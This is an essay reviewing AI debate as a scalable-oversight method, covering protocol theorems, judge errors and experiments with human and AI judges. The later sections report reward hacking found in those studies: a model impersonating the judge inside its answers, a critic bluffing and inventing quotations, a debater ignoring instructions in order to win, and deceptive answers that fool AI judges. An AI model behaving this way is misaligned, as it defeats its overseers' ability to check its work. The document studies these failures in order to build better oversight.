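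PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the solution takes. The proof relies on an older result, which turns any such problem into a question about a game: can Alice make an opening statement and then answer each of Bob's replies, whatever he says, so that a simple check at the end comes out in her favor? Irving and colleagues let the judge carry out that check.

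If a debate has 20 turns with ten possible statements per turn, there are 10²⁰ possible debates. The judge needs to see only one, because perfect players choose the best statement every time. Similarly, a beginner who can't evaluate Go moves can watch two experts play and count the score at the end.

Irving and colleagues call this an analogy and don't expect real AI systems to solve everything in PSPACE. If the analogy holds, though, AI systems could learn to truthfully answer questions that are too hard for the judge to answer alone.

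Their procedure for predicting how a process unfolds works only if no chance is involved. Otherwise, Alice can choose a convenient outcome at each step. If her story has 20 steps, each with a 50% chance, every step will look plausible when the judge checks it, but the whole story has a chance of about one in a million. Many scenarios about the future of AI, both hopeful and alarming, are stories of this kind. Irving and colleagues did not settle how to debate them.

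### A flaw that neither side can find

The theorem gives both players unlimited computing power, so Bob always knows which half of Alice's count is wrong, but real debaters often won't know which part of an argument is wrong. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that when people debated physics questions before human judges, a dishonest debater could make a long case with a fatal flaw that neither side could locate. They call these obfuscated arguments and had no remedy for them, although they had already changed the rules to prevent simpler tricks. For example, their rules for AI debaters save a copy of the system when it makes a statement, so that the opponent can question the copy if the debater later reinterprets an ambiguous statement.

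To build an obfuscated argument, a debater starts with a wrong answer and looks for a related claim that would probably be true if the answer were right, and has about a 50% chance of being true anyway. The debater argues that this claim is true and supports the answer, then repeats the process with new claims. If ten such claims are independent, the chance that at least one is false is 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or about 99.9%, but neither debater knows which claims are false.

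Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with a huge number that is not prime. The honest debater can prove this with a mathematical test that doesn't reveal the number's factors. The dishonest debater picks some number *X* and says that there is no prime factor below *X* and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these claims must be false, but would have to factor the number to say which. The dishonest debater can answer in kind, saying that there must be a mistake somewhere in the honest proof. (Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a judge in practice, because the two arguments look so different. In the physics debates, the arguments looked much more alike.)

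Checking an argument's steps at random helps only if flaws are common. If an argument has 100 steps and one is wrong, a judge who checks ten has a 10% chance of finding the error. If 30 are wrong, the chance of finding at least one is about 98%. Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument if it is short enough to search, or if it would take many errors to overturn it. They believe many important decisions can't be justified by either kind of argument.

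They also point out that experts often have good reason to be 90% confident without being able to write out an argument that a layperson could check. A physicist who has solved hundreds of similar problems may sense that an approach is wrong. Debate is poorly suited to this kind of knowledge, which probably includes a superforecaster's feel for how fast the world changes.

The dispute over long arguments about AI risk looks similar. A skeptic may say that such an argument must go wrong somewhere without being able to say where. An honest debater would say the same about an obfuscated argument, but so would a dishonest debater faced with a sound one. Someone who sincerely builds a long case from claims that each seem likely can also fail to notice a flaw in it.

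The resemblance is weaker for Carlsmith's argument, which has only six premises. The superforecasters could say which ones they doubted, but nobody could check who was right about them. Methods that help debaters find a flawed step would do little to resolve such a dispute.

### Protocols for debaters with limited computing power

In 2023, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed doubly-efficient debate, in which one debater writes out the whole argument and the other points to a faulty step. The judge can then decide the debate with a single judgment. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) notes that the debaters' work still grows with the size of the full argument. If every claim rests on ten others, for example, there are a million claims six levels down. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an AI system may have an argument that is short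 in its own terms but too long to write out in steps a person can judge.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) therefore changes the second debater's task. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives each one a probability of being true and doesn't have to say which is false. Alice can then challenge one of his probabilities as too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

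Suppose Alice's argument depends on 100 steps, one of which is false, and neither debater can identify which one. Bob gives each step a 99% probability of being true. To show that his estimates are wrong, Alice would have to know something about where the flaw is, and using that knowledge would help expose it. But 99% for every step is hard to distinguish from 100%, and at 100% her conclusion would be true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues deal with this by requiring the argument to be stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities must not change the conclusion. If the argument is stable, an honest debater can win with about as much computation as the opponent uses.

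One way to make an argument stable is to support each claim with several pieces of evidence and go with what most of them support. This assumes that the pieces are independent, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that asking the judge can't establish this. The forum post *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction* examines this gap. Five studies based on the same faulty data look like five separate pieces of evidence, but they all fail together.

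In October 2026, Li and colleagues presented a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. In their example, both sides accept that a claim is justified if most of the published papers on it are correct and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers, and Alice says that 66 qualify. If the claim is unjustified, no more than 49 do, so Alice is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a 26% chance of choosing one she is wrong about, even if he knows nothing about the papers.

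If Alice says that only 50 papers qualify, one mistake could overturn her conclusion, and Bob may have only a 2% chance of finding it. The protocol lets Bob object that her case is too sensitive to small errors, and she then loses at once, even if all 50 papers are sound. An honest debater therefore needs an argument that can withstand small errors, and some true claims may not have one.

Li and colleagues measure this with a quantity called fractional block sensitivity, written ρ. Bob's best random choice finds a false subclaim with a probability of at least 1/ρ. In the example, ρ is about 4 if Alice says 66 and 50 if she says 50. For an argument that needs every step to be true, ρ is the number of steps. If the debate goes down *d* levels before the judge decides, then

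**chance of catching a false claim ≥ 1 ÷ ρᵈ**

With ρ = 4 and three levels, each run has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false claim, so about 190 repetitions would catch one 95% of the time. Checking everything would take 99³ judgments, or about 970,000.

Li and colleagues' new protocol also has a stronger guarantee than prover-estimator debate. Honesty is each player's best strategy whatever the other does, and this holds for every question, which should make training easier. In prover-estimator debate, Bob has a winning answer to any dishonest strategy, but he may have to tailor it to what Alice does, and the guarantee holds on average over many questions.

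Li and colleagues call the protocol instance-optimal because they proved that no protocol can do fundamentally better on the same problem if debaters can get the judge's answers but can't inspect how the judge reaches them. With three levels and a ρ of at least 4 at each, any method that is right 95% of the time needs at least 58 human judgments. Getting around this limit would require knowing something about how people judge, beyond the answers they give.

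By this measure, Carlsmith's six premises are easy to handle. If they were plain statements that all had to be true, ρ would be 6, and a judge could check all six. This again suggests that the hard part is judging each premise.

### How much the judge has to read

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, ask how little of a debate the judge can read and still be sure of the right verdict. They call the minimum number of bits (single yes-or-no symbols) the Debate Query Complexity. Suppose Alice writes out a calculation made of *m* simple logical steps, and Bob points to one that he says is wrong. The judge needs at most

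**log₂ *m* + 3 bits**

For a calculation of a million steps, it takes about 20 bits to say which step Bob means. Three more bits give Alice's result at that step and the two inputs to it, for a total of about 23. Doubling the length of the calculation adds only one bit.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any problem debate can decide efficiently, the number of bits the judge has to read grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. The judge can't read many fewer than that if the answer depends on every bit of the question. For a million-bit question of this kind, the judge has to read about 20 bits.

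These 23 bits can be reconciled with Li and colleagues' 190 debates because the two results make different assumptions about Bob. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the debaters unlimited computing power, so Bob can point straight at an error, whereas Li and colleagues let him choose at random among claims he can't assess. A bit also represents much less work than a human judgment. Anyone can check a logical step with two inputs in seconds, while deciding whether a research paper is correct may take days. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debates between real language models would need so few checks.

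### What each result assumes about the judge

| Result | What the judge must get right | Which facts the judge needs |
|---|---|---|
| Original debate game | The last claim in the debate | Genuine excerpts from any evidence in dispute |
| Doubly-efficient debate | The one step in dispute | The written argument and whatever that step refers to |
| Prover-estimator debate | The last subclaim | Enough to judge that subclaim, with independent evidence if stability depends on a majority |
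| Instance-optimal debate | The last subclaim, and whether each claim really follows from its parts | Enough to judge that subclaim |
| Debate Query Complexity | One logical step | Any chosen bit of the question or the debate |

All five results also assume that judges share no bias, because the proofs treat the judge's answer at the final step as correct. Irving and colleagues use a coin toss to show why debate needs facts. Debating whether the coin landed heads is useless if nobody ever reveals the result, and a debate about extinction by 2100 has the same problem.

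### Random errors and shared errors

Real judges make mistakes, and the damage depends on the kind of mistake. If each judge is wrong 20% of the time, at random and independently of the others, a majority of three judges will be wrong about 10% of the time, and a majority of nine about 2%. This is an example of the jury theorem of the Marquis de Condorcet, an 18th-century mathematician.

A majority vote among judges doesn't correct a mistake that most of them share. Many people think 91 is prime, though it is 7 × 13. In a debate about how many primes there are up to 100, a dishonest Alice could put her extra prime at 91. Bob's challenges would lead the judge to that number, but a judge who thinks it is prime would side with Alice. If 60% of people believe 91 is prime, a single judge picked at random is wrong 60% of the time, and a majority of nine is wrong 73% of the time.

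In *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris warns that if judges make systematic errors, debaters can steer the argument toward the judges' blind spots. Juries help when jurors' errors are fairly uncorrelated, but can make a shared bias worse. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) call exploiting a judge's errors "judge hacking" and argue that what matters is how a judge does on the worst claims a debater could reach, not on average claims. For example, if a judge is reliably wrong about only 1% of possible final claims, and a liar can choose among 500 of them, the chance that at least one will fool the judge is 99%.

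A panel of AI judges may be especially prone to shared errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that the mistakes of nine language models overlapped so much that the panel was equivalent to about two independent votes. The best single model did better than the panel.

More argument can correct some shared errors. If Bob gets another turn, he can point out that 7 × 13 = 91, which works because anyone can check the multiplication. It is much harder to correct a shared impression that extinction is too strange to happen, or that new technology always ends badly. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) observes that exposing a flaw helps only if the judge recognizes it as one.

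*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) discusses how to strengthen debates to tolerate some systematic errors. The designer has to assume a limit on how often such errors occur, and that limit would have to come from experiments on people. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also calls for experiments on whether human judges are good enough for debate to work.

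### Ideal players and questions with defined answers

The theorems show who wins if both sides play well enough, but not that training will produce such players. Irving and colleagues describe one way training could fail. Two systems learn to be honest and to expose lies. Once neither lies, they lose the skill of exposing lies for lack of practice, and then one of them starts lying again and wins for a while. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) adds that a losing debater might complicate the argument on purpose, hoping for a lucky verdict, or try to bribe or threaten the judge, and that a threat can work without being real if the judge believes it.

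The theorems also require every question to have a definite answer that follows from claims a judge can decide. "How many primes are there up to 16?" meets this condition, but "What is the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100?" does not unless people first agree on what would make one probability the right answer.

For questions that a debate can't settle, Irving and colleagues want the judge to reward a debater who admits ignorance and successfully defends that position. Alice might argue that nobody can choose between 0.38% and 3% on present evidence, and Bob would then have to produce evidence that favors one of them. The judge must not accept claims of ignorance too easily, or debaters could avoid every hard question. If Alice claims ignorance when the evidence does favor one answer, and Bob can't show this, the judge may never find out.

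## Experiments on debate as a test of answers and as a training signal

Irving and colleagues left it to experiments to show whether judges would reach correct verdicts in practice. Two early experiments were discouraging. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) used questions about science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. For each question, professional writers wrote a short argument for the correct answer and another for a tempting wrong one, each with a few quotations from the story. Then 194 online workers had 90 seconds to pick an answer, and could look through the story as they did so. On the questions with the most tempting wrong answers (about half of the total), they were right 68% of the time with the story alone, 73% when they also saw the quotations, and 72% when they saw both the quotations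 and the arguments.

The arguments in that experiment didn't respond to each other, so Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) added rebuttals in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. They gave 16 selected judges five minutes per judgment. The judges were right 72% of the time with arguments and rebuttals, and 75% with only the story and the quotations. That difference could be due to chance, but there was no sign that debate helped.

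### Stories the judge can't read

In both experiments, the judges could search the story for themselves, so they may not have needed the arguments much. Michael and colleagues hid the story from the judges. The debaters, most of them from New York University's debate team, could reveal short excerpts, which the software marked as genuine. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. The evidence is only moderately strong, because the difference is barely significant (p = 0.04) and the researchers added consultancy partway through the project, after the mix of participants had changed.

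Human consultants who defended the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, debate lost its advantage over consultancy, with judge accuracy of 78% for debate and 80% for consultancy. GPT-4 kept repeating quotations it had already used. It was also unconvincing when it defended the wrong answer, and judges were right 87% of the time in those cases, compared with 74% when it defended the right one.

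A few months later, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got better results from AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. They had GPT-4 Turbo write 16 versions of each argument and used the one a second model rated most persuasive. The human results in the table come from a final test with 953 judgments.

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate | Reading the story |
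|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | 89% (from an earlier study) |

More persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, because their arguments for the correct answer improved more than their arguments for the wrong one. More persuasive consultants, who argue without an opponent, made the judge less accurate. This is encouraging for training AI systems to win debates, since it suggests that rewarding persuasiveness can make judges more accurate when an opponent is present.

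Human judges' confidence also helped predict whether they were right. They were at least 75% sure in about two thirds of the debates, and they were right in 94% of those. Confident judges were less reliable in Michael and colleagues' debates, where those who claimed at least 95% confidence were right 88% of the time.

Khan and colleagues point out that their results depend on verified quotations. Without them, a debater defending the wrong answer could invent a different story, and the judge would have no way to tell.

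### Information gaps and capability gaps

A judge who hasn't read the story has an information gap, and she can usually answer the question once she sees the right paragraph. A judge with a capability gap has all the evidence and still can't tell what follows from it, like someone who reads every line of a mathematical proof but can't follow the reasoning.

People who supervise advanced AI will often face both. They won't have time to read everything a system did during a long task, and a debater could help by quoting the part that matters. But the harder problem is a system that reasons better than its supervisor. People may have its whole proof or program and still be unable to find the mistake, and quotations alone won't help them.

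Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested both kinds of gap in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. They drew 128 questions from each of nine sets. In three of the sets, the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic and college-level questions with images, the debaters and the judge had the same information. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued each side, and the judges were the same model or weaker ones.

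Debate beat consultancy on all nine tasks. When the judge couldn't see the article, debate also beat letting the judge answer alone, though it wasn't as good as showing the judge the article. When no information was hidden from the judge, debate had little or no advantage over the judge answering alone. Kenton and colleagues suggest that this may understate what debate can do, because developers train models to answer questions directly and probably give them little practice in judging debates.

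Debate's advantage over consultancy is less impressive than it sounds, because the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, judges with a human consultant were right 74% of the time overall and about 60% of the time when the consultant defended the wrong answer, so they must have been right about 88% of the time when the consultant defended the correct one. If the consultants had defended the correct answer 90% of the time, and the judges had responded in the same way, consultancy would have reached about 85% accuracy, which is as good as debate.

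Kenton and colleagues therefore also let the AI choose which answer to defend. In consultancy, the judge was equally likely to believe the AI whether it had chosen correctly or not, so training on those verdicts could reinforce the AI's mistakes. When the AI faced an opponent, the judge was much better at rejecting wrong choices and slightly worse at accepting correct ones.

Debate has also had mixed results with more recent judges when no information is hidden from them. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* includes tests on little-known scientific and technological developments, with Claude Opus 4.5 arguing both sides. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85% to 79%. The paper covers more than 40 experiments with AI judges, so a few differences of this size could easily arise by chance.

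### When a critic helps

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (May 2026), Ethan Elasky, Frank Nakasako and Naman Goyal studied when debate helps a weaker model judge a stronger one. They used 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles in which the solver must work out the rule that transforms one grid into another. A strong model proposed a solution. A second copy of that model, the critic, said whether it agreed and why, and both could then add more arguments. A weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The researchers compared this with open consultancy, in which the proposer defended its own solution without a critic. In June, they added three tests on mathematics in *When does debate help a weak judge?*

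The scores below are macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to recognizing correct and incorrect solutions. If 61% of solutions are correct, a judge who approves all of them is 61% accurate but has a macro-F1 of 0.38.

| Task | Debaters / judge | Solution only | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.773 |
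| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.739 |
| Math | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 |
| Math | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 |
| Math | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 |

Debate was significantly better than consultancy in five of the eight rows. A commenter on the June post worried that macro-F1 overstates debate's advantage, because a judge who approves and rejects in balanced numbers scores higher even when guessing. Elasky and colleagues replied by reporting plain accuracy, which rose in the same five rows by 2.5 to 10.9 percentage points.

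The logic results are the best evidence here that debate can help across a capability gap. Gemini 3.1 Pro could solve 63% of the puzzles alone and its judge only 13%, yet the critic helped the judge a lot in identifying wrong solutions. The mathematics results are weaker evidence than they seem. The gpt-oss judge did better with debate than with consultancy, but it did just as well when it saw only the solution. The proposer's defense had made the judge less accurate, and the critic only reversed that effect.

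In the five original tests, debate helped only when the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. In every pair, the model was better at checking solutions than at producing them, so that advantage alone wasn't enough. The judge also had to check what the critic said. When the gpt-oss judge gave a correct verdict on code, it had done some checking of its own 82% of the time in consultancy, but only 31% in debate. The paper presents this condition as a hypothesis because it tested only five pairs of models.

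Even the successful judges may have relied heavily on the critic, since their scores were within three points of the critic's own. In the June post, Elasky and colleagues report that the larger Qwen judge's recall (the share of cases it labeled correctly) was 88% when the critic was right and 47% when the critic was wrong. Some of that drop must come from question difficulty, because critics make more mistakes on hard questions. But Elasky and colleagues think much of the judging was probably "rubber stamping", which would make the judge's verdict only as trustworthy as the critic.

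Further arguments after the critic's opening statement made almost no difference. This is surprising if debate works by narrowing a dispute until the judge can settle it, as in the prime-counting example. The same commenter said that this setup, in which the critic may agree with the proposer, sounded more like a grader with some extra help than adversarial debate. The results support giving a judge one independent critique, but they provide little evidence about what happens when both sides are determined to win.

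### Training debaters to win

All of these experiments used people or ready-made AI models. But debate is meant as a training method, and a system trained on thousands of verdicts might discover tricks that an untrained debater would not try.

Arnesen, Rein and Michael tested this in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024). Copies of a model debated each other about stories that the judge couldn't read, and training made them more likely to use the more successful kinds of argument. The judge became more accurate as the debaters learned to win. But the debaters again had information that the judge lacked, and they had to defend whichever answer they were assigned, so the experiment couldn't show whether training made a model choose better answers.

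To test debate as a training signal, researchers can compare it with reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which an AI judge scores a model's answers and the model learns to produce answers that score well. RLAIF is inexpensive and works for tasks that no computer program can grade, such as writing. Its main weakness is reward hacking, in which the model gets a high score by exploiting the judge's mistakes instead of doing the task well. An opponent in a debate might expose this, but it can also learn to exploit the judge. In one 2026 project, training by debate raised accuracy in mathematics, but the critic also learned to exploit the judge.

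In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash family on competition mathematics problems. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training. In ordinary RLAIF, the model played Alice, who wrote a solution, and the judge decided whether her final answer was correct. In debate, the same model also played Bob, who wrote a critique of the solution before the judge voted, and it learned from both roles. The judge voted eight times. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favor and Bob's was the rest, so if six votes went to Alice, she received 0.75 and Bob received 0.25.

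In these two conditions, the researchers used the correct answers only to measure progress. In a third, they rewarded Alice for matching the correct answer, to see how much a perfect judge would help.

| Source of Alice's reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge reads Alice's solution (RLAIF) | 72.6% |
| Judge reads Alice's solution and Bob's critique (debate) | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

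Debate closed 45% of the gap between ordinary RLAIF and training with the answer key (2.1 of 4.7 points). The gain is modest and is based on three training runs without Bob, four with Bob and one with the answer key. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.9% probability that debate has the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because they treated several attempts at the same problem as independent.

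After the peak, Alice's accuracy fell in ordinary RLAIF even though her rewards kept rising, but with debate it stayed close to its peak level. This difference matters more than the peak itself because a developer without an answer key can't see when accuracy starts to fall. A method that keeps accuracy steady is therefore much more useful than one that has to be stopped at the right moment.

Without an opponent, Alice learned to insert comments in which she pretended to be the judge or Bob. By 30% of the way through training, she did this about 90% of the time. The judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, and its checking became superficial. Such tricks seem easy to learn because the same weakness in a judge works on many problems, whereas each problem may need different mathematics. When the researchers trained the model on only a fifth of the problems, its skill at pleasing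 the judge carried over to new problems better than its mathematical skill did.

The researchers also weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its explanation to 50 words. Debate with one critique then worked less well, but letting Alice reply to Bob brought her accuracy almost back to the level reached with the normal judge. Her reply had made no difference with the normal judge. This fits the idea that debate is most useful to judges who can't work out the answer alone, although Elasky and colleagues found no benefit from rebuttals when no models were being trained.

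### A critic that bluffs

Bob also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs, his critiques grew much longer and he won on almost every problem, because the judge gave too much weight to length. Debate worked only after the researchers limited critiques to 50 to 150 words. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will teach players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them in a similar way.

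Bob still bluffed in short critiques. He used capital letters, insisted that Alice's errors were catastrophic and complained about small ambiguities in a problem's wording. With the weakened judge, he invented quotations. Even when instructed to confirm correct solutions, he learned to attack them, because his reward depended on Alice losing. When the researchers told Alice to give wrong answers, the same pressure to win soon led her to ignore the instruction and solve the problems.

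Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a blog post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, argue that Bob's dishonesty is mostly acceptable. Developers would discard his critiques after training and keep only Alice's first answer, so Bob's job is to challenge that answer as hard as possible, like a lawyer who argues a case whether or not the client is guilty. But they worry that the word limit could also stop Bob from explaining a subtle mistake.

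I would worry more about Bob's bluffing, because he and Alice are the same model. Even if developers discard his critiques, the model keeps what it learned from writing them.

The experiment measured whether final answers were correct, so it can't show whether a model that practices bluffing becomes less honest in other work.

A further test bears on Irving and colleagues' assumption that refuting a lie is easier than telling one. Kenton and colleagues used the answer key to reward Bob for leading the judge to the true verdict, whether Alice was right or wrong. Bob improved slowly. In a separate test, he learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones reasonably well, so his main difficulty was probably convincing the judge. The judge may have been too hard to persuade, or its votes may have been too erratic for Bob to learn from.

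### Questions with an answer key

Nearly all of these experiments use questions with known answers, because researchers otherwise couldn't tell whether debate had helped. The results are therefore a poor guide to questions on which the evidence is disputed. A judge can check a critic's claim that a mathematical step is wrong more decisively than a claim that an experiment is badly designed or that an essay is unconvincing.

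The judges also had nothing at stake and no settled view. Michael and colleagues list the lack of prior views as a limitation, because strong opinions or confirmation bias might change the result. Other researchers have since tested judges who already hold a view.

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes models trained, without debate, to earn high scores from AI judges on tasks that have no answer key. Models trained with judges that reasoned before scoring did very well, but had learned to write deceptive answers that also earned high scores from other judges on a popular benchmark.

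Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest testing debate on these tasks by training with small models and using a much stronger model, kept out of the training, as a proxy for ground truth. This would be a useful next step, but the stronger model might accept the same wrong answers as the small judge.

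## Experiments on debate before judges who already hold a view

Two studies tested judges who, like the AI risk forecasters, already held opinions. In both, researchers asked each judge the same question about their beliefs before and after a debate.

### COVID-19 claims

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, chose COVID-19 as their topic because people disagree strongly about it, yet scientific papers can settle many specific claims. They surveyed 650 people in the United States and selected 68 as judges. Half held mainstream views, and half were skeptics who thought that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks don't work. The 121 claims included one that pregnant women are at greater risk of severe illness and one that hydroxychloroquine consistently helps hospital patients.

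In each debate, two copies of GPT-4o argued for three rounds over whether a claim was true, and the judge could question them. In consultancy, one copy defended a randomly chosen side. The AIs could cite reliable and unreliable websites, but the judges had to rely on what the AIs told them. There were 448 sessions of each kind.

| Judges | Debate, before → after | Consultancy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
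| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Skeptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Debate raised accuracy by about seven points for both mainstream judges and skeptics. Rahman and colleagues report a much larger benefit for mainstream judges (15.2 points, compared with 4.7 for skeptics), but those figures are differences in final accuracy between debate and consultancy. They differ mainly because consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate and skeptics more accurate. The 4.7-point difference for skeptics could be due to chance.

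The skeptics began almost as accurate as the mainstream judges. Their strong opinions about the pandemic did not reliably lead them to wrong answers on the claims. For example, someone who distrusts masks can still correctly believe that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. The study is therefore a weaker test of whether debate can correct mistaken convictions than it first appears.

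### Keeping right answers and correcting wrong ones

A judge can become more accurate by correcting more wrong answers or by abandoning fewer right ones. The published percentages are detailed enough to calculate how many answers changed in each direction.

| | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 74 of 165 (45%) | 43 of 283 (15%) |
| Consultancy | 79 of 173 (46%) | 85 of 275 (31%) |

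Debate did better than consultancy because judges who started with the right answer kept it more often, not because it corrected a larger share of mistakes. When a consultant argued against a judge who was right, the judge gave in about half the time (71 of 140 sessions), whereas in a debate someone always defends the right answer.

Of the 83 judges who started out wrong and heard a consultant argue for the truth, 62 changed their minds. Overall, judges' final accuracy was 84% when the consultant defended the truth and 37% when it didn't. If judges had kept responding in the same way, a consultant who defended the truth 70% of the time would have produced the same accuracy as debate. Adding an opponent protects judges from a consultant who defends the wrong answer, but it also makes a consultant who defends the truth less persuasive.

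The judges' initial confidence matters for the comparison with the forecasters, who were mostly sure of their views.

| Initial confidence | Wrong answers corrected (debate / consultancy) | Right answers abandoned (debate / consultancy) |
|---|---|---|
| Low (0–40) | 61.5% / 53.6% | 11.8% / 40.7% |
| Moderate (40–70) | 50.0% / 46.5% | 20.2% / 35.6% |
| Strong (70–100) | 33.3% / 41.9% | 13.1% / 26.7% |

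Strongly confident judges corrected a third of their wrong answers after debate and somewhat more after consultancy. The differences in abandoned answers were all statistically significant, but none of the differences in correction was. Still, a third is a lot to correct in sessions that lasted about 11 minutes.

Debate also made judges' confidence a little more informative. The Brier score was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. In the version used here, which counts only one squared difference, someone who always reported 50% confidence would score 0.25. Judges did slightly better than that after debate and worse after consultancy.

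The comparison between the two methods isn't entirely fair. All 68 judges did consultancy first, and Rahman and colleagues then chose 51 of them for the debates, favoring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. Better judges with more practice might have kept more of their right answers under either method. The seven-point gain within the debate sessions doesn't depend on this comparison, but nobody measured how much judges would have improved just by thinking again.

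### Ten unfamiliar topics

In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), Maria Victoria Carro, Denise Mester and colleagues suggested measuring judges' prior beliefs and testing whether debate reduces the influence of those beliefs. They did this with 507 people and several AI judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026). Each person judged only one claim, so practice could not affect the results.

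The researchers picked ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about, such as mirror-image biological molecules. For each topic, they wrote a true and a false general belief, and ten pairs of specific statements that followed from them. One false belief was that nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft. A person who holds it will probably also believe that the United States only funded exploratory research on supersonic airliners in the 1970s. In fact, it banned supersonic passenger flights, which restricted an existing market.

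About half of the judges in each condition held the false general belief. Some judges chose between two specific statements, read a three-round exchange between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Others heard from a single consultant instead.

| | People | Accuracy before → after | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% → 57.6% | 19 of 54 (35%) | 4 of 38 (11%) |
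| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% → 48.8% | 16 of 39 (41%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |

As with the COVID-19 claims, debate corrected no more of the judges' mistakes than consultancy did, but it preserved far more of their right answers. This repeated result makes the pattern more credible because these debate judges were not selected for doing well in consultancy.

With 92 people, the margin of error is about ten points in either direction, so the final accuracy of 57.6% might be no better than the 50% that guessing would produce. These judges also started unusually low, at 41.3%, compared with 48.5% for human judges across all the experiments before they read anything. A group that started low by bad luck would probably improve if its members guessed again. But luck doesn't explain the whole gain, because people who were guessing would abandon right and wrong answers about equally often, and these judges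 abandoned wrong answers more readily.

Debate corrected about a third of wrong answers whether the judges' general belief was true or false (6 of 18 and 13 of 36, respectively). Accuracy rose more among judges whose general belief was false, from 20.0% to 44.4%, compared with 61.7% to 70.2% among the others, because they had more mistakes to correct. They were still wrong more often than right after the debate.

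### Related claims, confidence and votes

If a debate changes what someone believes about a topic, it should also help them answer related questions. To test this, Carro and colleagues had 89 people read a debate on one statement and then answer a question about a related one. After reading about American policy on supersonic flight, for instance, a judge might be asked whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. The debaters were told to argue consistently from a general belief about the topic, so the debate contained clues to the second question.

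These judges were right 58.4% of the time, up from 50.6% on the first question. Their final accuracy was almost the same as in the main condition, which the researchers take as a sign that the benefit carries over. The evidence is thin, because the result is not significantly better than chance and the difference between the two conditions could plausibly be as large as 13 to 15 points in either direction.

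Judges who were more confident after a debate were more likely to be right. Of the judges who had read a debate about the statement they were judging, 61.3% were right. Among those who reported at least 85% confidence, 75.0% were right. Only about a quarter were that confident, so a developer who used only their verdicts would discard most of the total. Consultancy raised average confidence the most, from 57% to 73%, but accuracy fell slightly.

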